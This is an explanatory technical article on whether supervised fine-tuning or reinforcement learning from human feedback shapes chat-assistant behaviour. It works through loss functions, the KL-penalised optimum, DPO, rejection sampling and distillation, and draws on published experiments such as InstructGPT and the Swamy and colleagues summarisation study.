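# Whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes chat assistants

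## The two training stages and what "driving behaviour" can mean

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a base model, which is a language model trained on a very large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then train it further, and the method that OpenAI made standard in 2022 has two main stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers, known as demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, a second model fitted to human preferences scores them, and training raises the scores. Researchers disagree about which stage produces the behaviour users see, and about whether developers need RLHF when their demonstrations are good.

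Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "drives behaviour" for several different claims. These are easier to tell apart once the training procedure is clear.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model given the text "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that the training text may contain lists of questions, which makes another question a plausible continuation.

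In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, though on other tries it answered about half the time.

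So base models often have the ability to answer questions without the habit of doing so. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving six base models 500 mathematics questions and having another model judge whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was wrapped in a short description of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The wrapper made an answer the likelier continuation without any further training. All six models could also reach correct solutions if allowed several attempts.

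An assistant has to do this reliably for any request, without a carefully built prompt, and stop when the answer is finished. The RLHF Book includes a small exercise that shows a model learning to do so. Readers train a one-billion-parameter base model by SFT on a public set of human-written answers and print its output every 50 steps. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

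### The pipeline, step by step

Training begins with demonstrations. People (or, more often now, other models) write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers put each pair into a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training, gives the SFT loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\text{SFT loss}=\sum_{(x,\,y)}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)-\dots-\log\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})\Big]$$

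Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its demonstration, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$; the sum runs over every such pair. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and each $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model assigns to the demonstration's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Pretraining uses the same loss, but in fine-tuning developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers and not user queries.

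Next come the rankings. In OpenAI's version, labelers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and put them in order. With $K$ answers that gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. From these pairs developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs by removing the last layer of an SFT model and putting a numerical output in its place. For one prompt, the loss is an average over its pairs:

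$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)}\log \sigma\!\left(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)$$

The number of pairs is $\binom{K}{2}$, and in each pair the labeler ranked answer $y_w$ above answer $y_l$. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on the answers of many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the user preferred its answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives GPT-4's answer a score of 1.5 and the other 0.5 (these scores are invented). The difference is 1, so the predicted probability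 of the user's choice is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, the probability falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. In both cases, training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other, but the adjustment is nearly three times as strong when the scores are swapped.

Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss, which depends only on the difference between them. The label records only which answer was preferred. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the reward model needs many pairs to learn which of those properties led to the preference.

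A reward model is useful before any reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model, or a person, rates highest, without changing the model that wrote the answers.

RLHF goes further and changes the model. It draws a prompt, has the model in training write an answer, scores the answer and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then it does this again with the adjusted model. The quantity it tries to make large is

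$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and answers $y$ that the current model $\pi_\theta$ generates. $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the trained model is twenty times as likely as the SFT model to give some answer, the logarithm is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer's reward falls by about 0.3 points.

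Training holds the model back because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without that restraint, the model can drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons.

OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for the updates, an algorithm that limits the size of each step. The three datasets in its 2022 experiment were small by today's standards, with about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

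RLHF is one member of a larger family. Preference optimisation covers any training on comparisons of answers, with or without a separate reward model. Its best-known other member is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which works on the stored pairs directly:

$$\text{DPO loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

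This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss for one pair, with the score replaced by $\beta$ times $g_\theta(y)$, the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since SFT. DPO takes little compute because it needs no fresh answers from the model during training, and according to Lambert, it was the dominant method for openly released models in 2024. People often say "RLHF" when they mean DPO or the whole family, so a claim about "RLHF" in the literature may concern a model that never went through reinforcement learning.

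### Three questions inside one dispute

Lambert, like many practitioners, says that SFT teaches the model to answer in a question-and-answer format, while preference training modifies whole answers and makes the model more flexible. That may well be right, but saying that one stage "drives" behaviour could be a claim about size, substitution or source.

One meaning of "driving behaviour" is how much behaviour changes when developers add a stage. In principle this is easy to measure by comparing the model just before the stage with the model just after, but the answer depends on the starting point. SFT will tend to look large simply because it starts from a base model that may not answer at all, while RLHF starts from a model that already does. SFT will look smaller if the comparison is with a base model given a helpful prompt.

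Even the "before" model, the SFT baseline, had already benefited a little from the labelers' rankings. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass, but they continued because further passes raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They then picked the final SFT model by its score from the reward model, which was trained on the labelers' rankings.

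The substitution question is whether the other stage could have produced the same change, given good enough data. A stage can make an enormous difference and still be replaceable. For example, if RLHF teaches a model to open with a direct answer, supervised fine-tuning on ten thousand demonstrations that do so might have taught it the same thing.

Much depends on what "good enough" means. Liu, Shi and Sun list the usual reasons for going beyond SFT: good demonstrations are expensive, questions of tone and harmlessness rarely have one correct answer, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. These are good reasons for a developer with a limited budget, but they do not show that SFT would fail if ideal answers were available. Someone who says "SFT is enough" may therefore not disagree with someone who says "in practice you need RLHF".

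RLHF can also substitute for SFT, though The RLHF Book is sceptical of this. It argues that developers cannot carry out most preference-data collection or reinforcement learning unless the model already has some basic ability to follow instructions.

One meaning of "driving behaviour" is being its source, which could be the training algorithm or the human judgments in the data. Ouyang and colleagues state that a model's final behaviour depends on the underlying model, the fine-tuning data and the method together, and one of their examples shows why the last two need separating. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT (their RLHF model) produced an answer stating that nobody could accurately predict it and listing the factors involved. The researchers suspected that this over-hedging arose partly because they had instructed labelers to reward humility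 about what one knows, and the reward model had learned that preference. If so, the hedging originated in the labelers' instructions and reached the model through RLHF. The same instructions, given to people writing demonstrations, could have produced hedging through SFT.

An experiment can also hold the human judgments fixed and vary the procedure, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) did for summarisation. The researchers trained one set of models with DPO on a fixed collection of human comparisons. For the other set, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, starting from the same SFT model, then drew 25 fresh summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the top and bottom summaries. Both sets used the same optimiser, optimiser settings and number of training steps.

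GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the models trained on fresh summaries. No new human judgments had been added, so the difference has to come from the procedure. This somewhat surprised the researchers, who had proved that the two routes end at the same model under idealised assumptions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express exactly what the assistant model can. The result is narrow because both arms used preference optimisation, so it does not settle how either would compare with SFT on excellent demonstrations.

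### Two cases that blur the line

The distinction between the stages looks crisp in the equations. Two common practices make it much less so.

Developers can sample answers from their own model, have people rate them, and run SFT on only the best. OpenAI used a similar method called FeedME, which combined human demonstrations with model answers that labelers had given the top rating. When a reward model rates the answers instead, the procedure is usually called rejection sampling, and it was part of the training of both Llama 2 and DeepSeek R1.

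Rejection sampling uses the same per-token loss as SFT, but the model generates the answers and human judgment is used to evaluate them, as in RLHF. Lambert classifies it as the simplest kind of preference optimisation.

There is a mathematical reason to side with him. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following a derivation by Qin and Springenberg, shows that SFT on filtered answers pushes up a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if an answer passes the filter and 0 if it does not, and let $\pi_0$ be the model that wrote the answers. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the average reward of the model in training is

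$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[R(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,R(y)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\text{constant}$$

The equality re-weights the old model's answers by how much more likely the new model is to give them, and it holds if the new model gives no answer that the old one never could. The inequality follows from $u \ge 1+\log u$ for any positive $u$. What remains on the right is, up to scale and sign, the SFT loss on the answers that passed, so making those answers more likely raises a lower bound on the average reward.

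The lower bound is exact when the new model still matches the old one, where the ratio $u$ is 1, and it loosens as the ratio moves away from 1. At a ratio of 1.1 the bound is 1.095, but at a ratio of 3 it is only 2.1. So one round of SFT on top-rated answers is close to reinforcement learning for small changes and a worse substitute for large ones, unless developers keep sampling and rating new answers.

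It also discards badly rated answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case in which every example has a reward of +1 and the data come from a fixed outside source. According to the paper, dropping the badly rated answers keeps training stable, and the model quickly learns to imitate those that remain. But the model is no longer pushed directly away from bad answers, as it is in DPO by the rejected half of each comparison.

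The procedure uses the SFT algorithm, but the ratings that filter its data are a source of human preference data. Claiming that "SFT alone" produced a model is therefore misleading if the model's SFT data was filtered this way.

The other practice is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes the usual form, in which a strong model's successful outputs become SFT data for a weaker one. If the strong model went through RLHF, its answers reflect that training in their length, tone and refusals. The weaker model can learn all of this by imitation, and its developers can truthfully report that they used no RLHF.

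Such a model is limited evidence on substitution. It shows that SFT can transmit the behaviour once answers of that kind exist, but not whether anyone could have obtained those answers without using RLHF at some earlier point.

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) offers a rare comparison of two SFT runs on the same multilingual base model, one using only human-produced data and the other using a mixture that included material from ChatGPT. The human-data version scored lower on certain benchmarks. This is not clear evidence that the effects of ChatGPT's RLHF carried over, because the datasets differed in other ways too. Much of the human-produced data came from old language-processing datasets fitted into templates, and ChatGPT's answers may have suited the benchmarks better.

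Training on distilled data is now normal. The RLHF Book reports that large synthetic datasets work best for SFT on most tasks. Synthetic data are also used in pretraining. In the test of base models on mathematics questions, only the Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without a conversational wrapper. A likely explanation, which *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) cites from Qwen's technical report, is that the pretraining text included question-and-answer pairs written by earlier Qwen models that had already been instruction-trained. Liu, Chen and colleagues call such base models "SFT-like" and found DeepSeek-V3-Base to be nearly a pure base model by comparison.

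*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns more generally that nobody can rule out such material in recent base models like Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it. RLHF may therefore have influenced a recent model even before any post-training.

### Which evidence answers which question

Comparing snapshots of one model saved before and after each stage is a good way to measure how much that stage changed the model's behaviour, because the base model is the same throughout. The comparison cannot show whether one stage could have produced the same changes as the other, because it covers only what each stage did with the data it was given.

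Testing for substitution requires training runs that leave out a stage. A single SFT-only model that matches its RLHF counterpart proves that SFT can replace RLHF, provided no RLHF-trained model influenced its demonstrations. Failures to match are weaker evidence, even when there are many, because better demonstrations might have closed the gap.

To find the source of a behaviour, researchers have to vary either the judgments or the training procedure while holding the other fixed. Swamy and colleagues varied the procedure and kept the judgments fixed. The opposite experiment would keep the procedure and change the instructions given to labelers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the effect of different instructions on the data, and ultimately on the model, needed more study.

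Released models are the easiest to compare, but the results are the hardest to interpret because the base model, data and algorithm usually all differ. Outsiders may not even know which algorithm was used. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) disclosed in a footnote that the deployed InstructGPT models used the same human feedback data as those in the InstructGPT paper but a "slightly different training method". Developers' own records can show which method was used, but they mostly provide evidence about size, because a company building a product has little reason to pay for a training run to test whether it could have skipped a stage.

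## What each training objective can teach in principle

In theory, one can work out what a model perfectly trained with SFT or RLHF would look like. No real training run produces such a model, but comparing the two ideals helps separate the effects of the objectives from those of the data or the details of training.

### The optimum of the RLHF objective

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The RLHF objective is the model's average reward minus the KL penalty:

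$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution over answers, where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the SFT probabilities and leaves

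$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. This model's probability for each answer is the SFT model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the SFT model gives one of three answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta$ at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the SFT probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to 1.75. Dividing each by 1.75 gives the optimal probabilities.

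| Answer | Reward | SFT model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 | under 0.0001 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.9998 |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 2.00 |

With $\beta$ at 1, a model that always gave C, the best answer, would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of $\log(1/0.05)$, or 3.0, for a total of −1.0. This is worse than the SFT model without further training, which scores 0.35 on the same objective. The optimum scores 0.56.

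If the SFT model assigns an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the answer's reward, because the formula only multiplies the SFT probability. This is the basis for the common claim that RLHF only brings out what is already in the model. The claim is correct about the optimum, where RLHF reweights the answers that SFT left possible.

Even if the SFT model could have produced everything the RLHF model says, that would not show which stage is responsible for what the RLHF model usually says. Users see one answer at a time, and in the example, RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$ changes the answer they are most likely to see from A to C.

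### Where reweighting stops being a good description

Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the practical case is a very rare answer. If we add a fourth answer, D, with an SFT probability of one in a billion and a reward of 5, its optimal probability is still below one in ten million when $\beta$ is 1, but about 6% when $\beta$ is 0.2.

Training would probably not find it directly, though. The model has to write D before the reward model can score it, and a million draws from the SFT model would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including D. Sampling therefore limits what training can teach about rare answers long before the formula does.

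Longer training can get around this to some extent. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If D begins like other well-rewarded answers, training on those makes its opening more common, so the model becomes more likely to produce D in later samples. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behavior rewarded on one prompt can spread to others where the SFT model hardly ever showed it. The three-answer example has neither effect because it treats each answer's probability as separately adjustable.

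Repeated rounds of training also let the model move further from the SFT model. Developers may use the model from one round as the reference for the KL penalty in the next. With the same reward model, the multiplier after $k$ rounds is $e^{kr/\beta}$, so two rounds with $\beta$ at 1 have the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ at 0.5. Each round can keep the model close to its reference, but after the first round that reference is no longer the original SFT model.

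Some developers drop the penalty. This is common in verifiable-reward training, where a program checks the answer. In *Q&A 3*, a session of his post-training course, Lambert broadly agrees with a viewer that the main reason for the penalty, an imperfect reward model, no longer applies there. DeepSeek-R1's objective includes the penalty, while the report on Kimi K3 doesn't mention one. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't reward staying close to the SFT model, and any model that always gives a top-scoring answer is optimal.

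SFT doesn't have the sampling problem, because someone else supplies the answer. If D is in the demonstrations, training directly makes it more likely, even if the model would never have written it. *UFT* (2025) applies this to reasoning by giving the model hints towards a solution and adding an SFT-style term that rewards predicting those hints. According to the paper, this helps the model learn new knowledge and raises the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. SFT therefore has the clearer advantage in introducing something the model would otherwise never say.

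### Why imitation spreads probability and reward concentrates it

With enough data and a flexible enough model, SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the demonstrations. If 70% of labelers answer a prompt with a plain sentence, 25% with a list and 5% with a joke, the ideal SFT model answers in the same proportions. Leaving out the lists would raise the loss sharply. A model that gave them a probability of 0.001 would have a loss of 6.9 on each list, and the lists would contribute 1.7 to the average loss over all the demonstrations.

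The RLHF objective is an average over answers the model itself generates, so an answer the model never gives contributes nothing. The KL penalty still favours some variety, but a lower $\beta$ weakens this effect.

The difference matters most when a model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. Suppose the ideal is a short answer 49.5% of the time, a long explanation 49.5% of the time and a muddled mixture of the two 1% of the time. Suppose also that training can reach only two models. One gives each kind of answer a third of the time. The other gives the short answer 98% of the time and each of the other two kinds 1% of the time.

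If the demonstrations come from the ideal distribution, SFT compares the models by the KL divergence of the ideal from the model. This is 0.36 for the even model and 1.59 for the concentrated one, so SFT favors the even model, although a third of its answers are muddled. If the same distribution is the RLHF optimum, RLHF compares them by the divergence of the model from the ideal, as in the last equation for $J$. This is 0.91 for the even model and 0.63 for the concentrated one, so RLHF favors the concentrated model, which nearly always does one good thing.

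The RLHF objective can either increase or reduce variety. In the table, the optimum at $\beta=1$ is more varied than the SFT model because the reward favours answers that the SFT model rarely gave. C dominates only at lower values of $\beta$. If two answers have the same reward, the optimum keeps them in the proportions that SFT gave them. How much variety real models lose is an empirical question.

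The SFT objective also doesn't require variety. If developers drew many answers from $\pi^*$ and used them as demonstrations, the ideal SFT model would be $\pi^*$. This is distillation, and it means that the two objectives can describe the same final models. The difference is that SFT needs someone to supply good answers in the right proportions, whereas RLHF needs a way to score the answers the model generates.

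### How DPO follows from the same optimum

The formula for $\pi^*$ also explains how DPO manages without a separate reward model. The expression for the reward above contained the awkward term $\beta\log Z$, which would require a sum over every possible answer. But the reward-model loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and $Z$ is the same for both:

$$r(y_w)-r(y_l)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l)}\right]$$

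Substituting the right-hand side into the reward-model loss and replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being trained gives the DPO loss. Swamy and colleagues credit this inversion to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023.

As a check, in the worked example with $\beta = 1$, the log ratios of the optimum's probabilities to the SFT probabilities are −0.56 for A, 0.44 for B and 1.44 for C. They rise in steps of 1, as the rewards do.

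DPO and RLHF therefore have the same target when the comparisons cover all the answers that matter, but can produce different models otherwise. If the stored comparisons involve only A and B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between those two. A model that gave A 4%, B 3.9% and C 92.1% would have almost the same loss as the optimum, regardless of C's quality. RLHF would sample C constantly and score it, and if C were bad, training would lower its probability.

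Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues that methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons need much wider coverage of possible answers to stay reliably close to the reference model. Swamy's group accepts that this contributes to DPO's weaker results in practice but doubts this is the full explanation, partly because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap.

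### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Goldberg (2023) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that he had been puzzled about why learning to imitate human-written answers wouldn't be enough. Of the several arguments for why it isn't, perhaps the most familiar is that SFT never shows the model its own mistakes.

During SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the earlier ones, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong at each token, and every token after an error is also bad, a 100-token answer will contain about five bad tokens on average. Doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. If the model recovered immediately after each error, the average for 100 tokens would be 0.1. By this argument, training the model on its own answers should teach it to recover.

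Swamy and colleagues doubt that language models can recover from mistakes the way robots can. A robot that drifts towards the edge of a road can steer back, but a language model can't delete a token it has written. This objection seems a bit too strong, because a model can write that its last step was wrong and start again, and a reward for the finished answer would encourage that. Demonstrations can also include corrections, but they will tend to address the demonstrators' mistakes, which may differ from the model's.

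Their other objection is about information. When a reward model scores a fresh answer, nobody has looked at that answer. The score comes from a model trained on comparisons that already existed, and processing data can lose information about human preferences but can't create any. (The labelers in OpenAI's pipeline did rank answers written by models, so human judgments of the models' mistakes entered the process there. They entered through the comparisons, which DPO could have used too.)

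A theorem in the same paper concerns a procedure that raises the probability of each demonstration and lowers the probability of an answer the model has just written to the same prompt. For the simplest version of this procedure, the average update is identical to that of ordinary SFT, so the contrast between the two answers adds nothing on average. Pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no net effect, because the probabilities must still sum to 1.

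A model can learn from its own answers only if it also has some judgment of which ones are better than others.

### Pushing bad answers down

With such a judgment available, reinforcement learning can do something that SFT can't do directly. Imagine that each of the three answers in the example has its own adjustable score, from which the model computes its probabilities. Ignoring the KL penalty, the average push that reinforcement learning gives to an answer's score is

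$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-\bar r\,\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward, 0.35 at the start. That comes to −0.245 for A, +0.163 for B and +0.083 for C. Training pushes A down because it is worse than average. It pushes B up harder than C at first, simply because the model gives B five times as often.

By comparison, one SFT step on a demonstration of C pushes C up by 0.95 and pushes A and B down by 0.70 and 0.25, their current probabilities. It pushes B down even though B is better than the model's usual answer, because the demonstration contains no information about B.

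Lambert accepts that SFT on curated answers is reinforcement learning with only positive examples, but he regards RLHF's ability to make below-average answers less likely as a huge difference between the two methods.

Training on negative examples can ruin a model. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep improving its objective by making a fixed set of bad answers less and less likely, even as the model gets worse. Removing those answers avoids the problem, but according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, the model then stays closer to the source of its training data, which limits how much it can improve before developers need to sample new answers.

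In principle, negative examples matter little when rewards are pass-or-fail. Suppose B and C pass and A fails, and developers run SFT on a very large sample of the SFT model's own passing answers. Ideally, the resulting model keeps the passing answers in their original proportions, with probability 0.83 for B and 0.17 for C, and gives A zero probability even though this round of training included no examples of A. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective approaches the same distribution, if a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.

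This equivalence depends on unlimited samples, complete training, and a pass-or-fail reward. If the reward is graded, a filter that accepts both B and C discards the information that C is better.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, propose a modified method, iw-SFT, to tighten the lower bound that connects filtered SFT to reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that iw-SFT multiplies the loss on each token by the ratio of the current model's probability to the reference model's.

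As shown earlier, the ordinary bound gives only 2.1 when the true ratio of new to old probability is 3. Suppose a recent copy of the model has a ratio of 2.8. Weighting by that ratio and applying the logarithm only to the remaining change gives $2.8\,(1+\log(3/2.8))$, or 2.99. The bound remains accurate because it now starts close to the current model.

Qin and Springenberg report that iw-SFT is competitive with more advanced reinforcement-learning algorithms, scoring 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), however, reports that iw-SFT did worse than plain SFT in some tests, such as with Llama-3.2-3B on one standard set of mathematics problems. In a comparison using filtered data, it raised the average score only from 30.28 to 31.86. That paper proposes a rival method, so its authors had an interest in the outcome, but the results at least suggest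 that a tighter bound doesn't reliably produce a better model.

*Agent Q* (2024), a paper on AI agents, reports that SFT on filtered samples has tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning in text generation, particularly in reasoning, and that its own experiments mostly showed the same.

Qin and Springenberg's argument depends on the judgment used to curate the data, so their title doesn't imply that ordinary demonstrations make RLHF redundant.

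### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

In a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman gave a different reason for going beyond imitation. According to Manke, Schulman led the OpenAI reinforcement-learning team that developed ChatGPT. Berkeley News later released the lecture as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

The Decoder reports the argument with an example in which a demonstration pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model already knows about the film, SFT teaches it to state what it knows. If the film was not in its training text, SFT teaches it to produce a confident title without knowing the answer. The demonstration is accurate in both cases, but what the model learns from it depends on what it already knew, and the person writing the answer usually doesn't know that.

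Demonstrations can also train a model to withhold information, if the demonstrator says "I don't know" about something the model does know. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the general problem that imitating demonstrators who know more or less than the model leaves it over- or underconfident. According to Schulman, using another model to write the demonstrations doesn't help, since its knowledge differs as well.

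Schulman argued that RLHF could help a model learn to admit when it doesn't know something. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If the model's guesses about obscure films are right 30% of the time, guessing has an average reward of −0.4, so training favours "I don't know". If it is right about capital cities 95% of the time, answering has an average reward of 0.9. The developers don't need to know in advance which facts the model has learned, because the average reward depends on how often it is right.

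Reinforcement learning can teach a model to admit ignorance only if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes what it knows from what it is guessing. Without one, it can't behave differently in the two cases. The reward must also be lower for a wrong answer than for an admission of ignorance. If both earn 0, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. Labelers who can't check a claim may well prefer a confident falsehood, and a reward model trained on their rankings will then encourage the behaviour that Schulman wanted to remove.

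Schulman's argument is strong against SFT on answers that people write without regard to what the model knows, but much weaker against SFT in general. Developers could ask the model each question several times, check its answers, and write "I don't know" demonstrations only for the questions it tends to get wrong. This procedure uses the SFT loss throughout, but it also includes the essential ingredient of reinforcement learning, evaluation of the model's own answers. Schulman's point therefore still holds as a claim about the data that honest behaviour requires.

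### Why judging may be easier than writing

People can often recognise a better answer than they could write. An ideal SFT model is on average as good as its demonstrations, while a model trained on judgments can move towards the best answers it can produce. In the example, the average reward rises from 0.35 to 1.38 without anyone writing a new answer. A higher reward means better answers only while the judgments remain accurate, and a reward model can badly misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on.

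This explains why comparisons are good data to collect, but not why developers should train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning when DPO can use the same comparisons directly. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in theory, the two-stage method should have no advantage over DPO.

The core of the proof can be shown in a simplified case with no reference model, $\beta$ set to 1, and a bonus for variety in place of the KL penalty. The optimum of the reinforcement-learning step is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Any language model $\pi$ also defines a reward, $r(y)=\log\pi(y)$. If the reward model can express all rewards of this form and no others, fitting it to the comparisons means finding the $\pi$ whose log-probabilities best explain people's choices, which is what a direct method does. Running reinforcement learning on that reward gives $e^{\log\pi(y)}=\pi(y)$, the same model.

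A second theorem covers the version with a reference model, where the direct method is DPO. It also assumes that the model being trained can represent the ideal solution.

The earlier experiment, where training on fresh summaries beat training on stored comparisons, is evidence that part of this account fails in practice. The researchers used the openly released Pythia models and measured how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

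| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on stored comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on stored comparisons, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on fresh summaries, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on fresh summaries, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When both started from SFT, training on fresh summaries added about 6 points over training on stored comparisons. Going from SFT to DPO on stored comparisons added about 24 points. The objective alone can't be credited with that larger gain, because the step also introduced new human judgments, but the result suggests that most of the improvement here was available without reinforcement learning.

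The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller gain. One was that extra samples just make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for fresh summaries raised the smaller model's score only from 56.1% to 56.6%. Another was that reward models benefit more from varied data. When the researchers restricted the comparisons to the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, a round of fresh summaries still raised the DPO model's score from 56.8% to 65.2%.

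They favour the explanation that judging summaries is simpler to learn than writing them. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple patterns. Training a reward model therefore finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains a model to score well by that rule. DPO has to train a model to write summaries directly from the same limited data. In support of this explanation, they found that a reward model much smaller than the summarising model picked out that model's best summaries nearly as well as a reward model of equal size.

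If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. In a test with two-word summaries, a round of fresh samples raised the DPO model's score only from 21.9% to 23.2%. This result isn't decisive on its own, because two-word summaries also leave almost no room for mistakes to accumulate.

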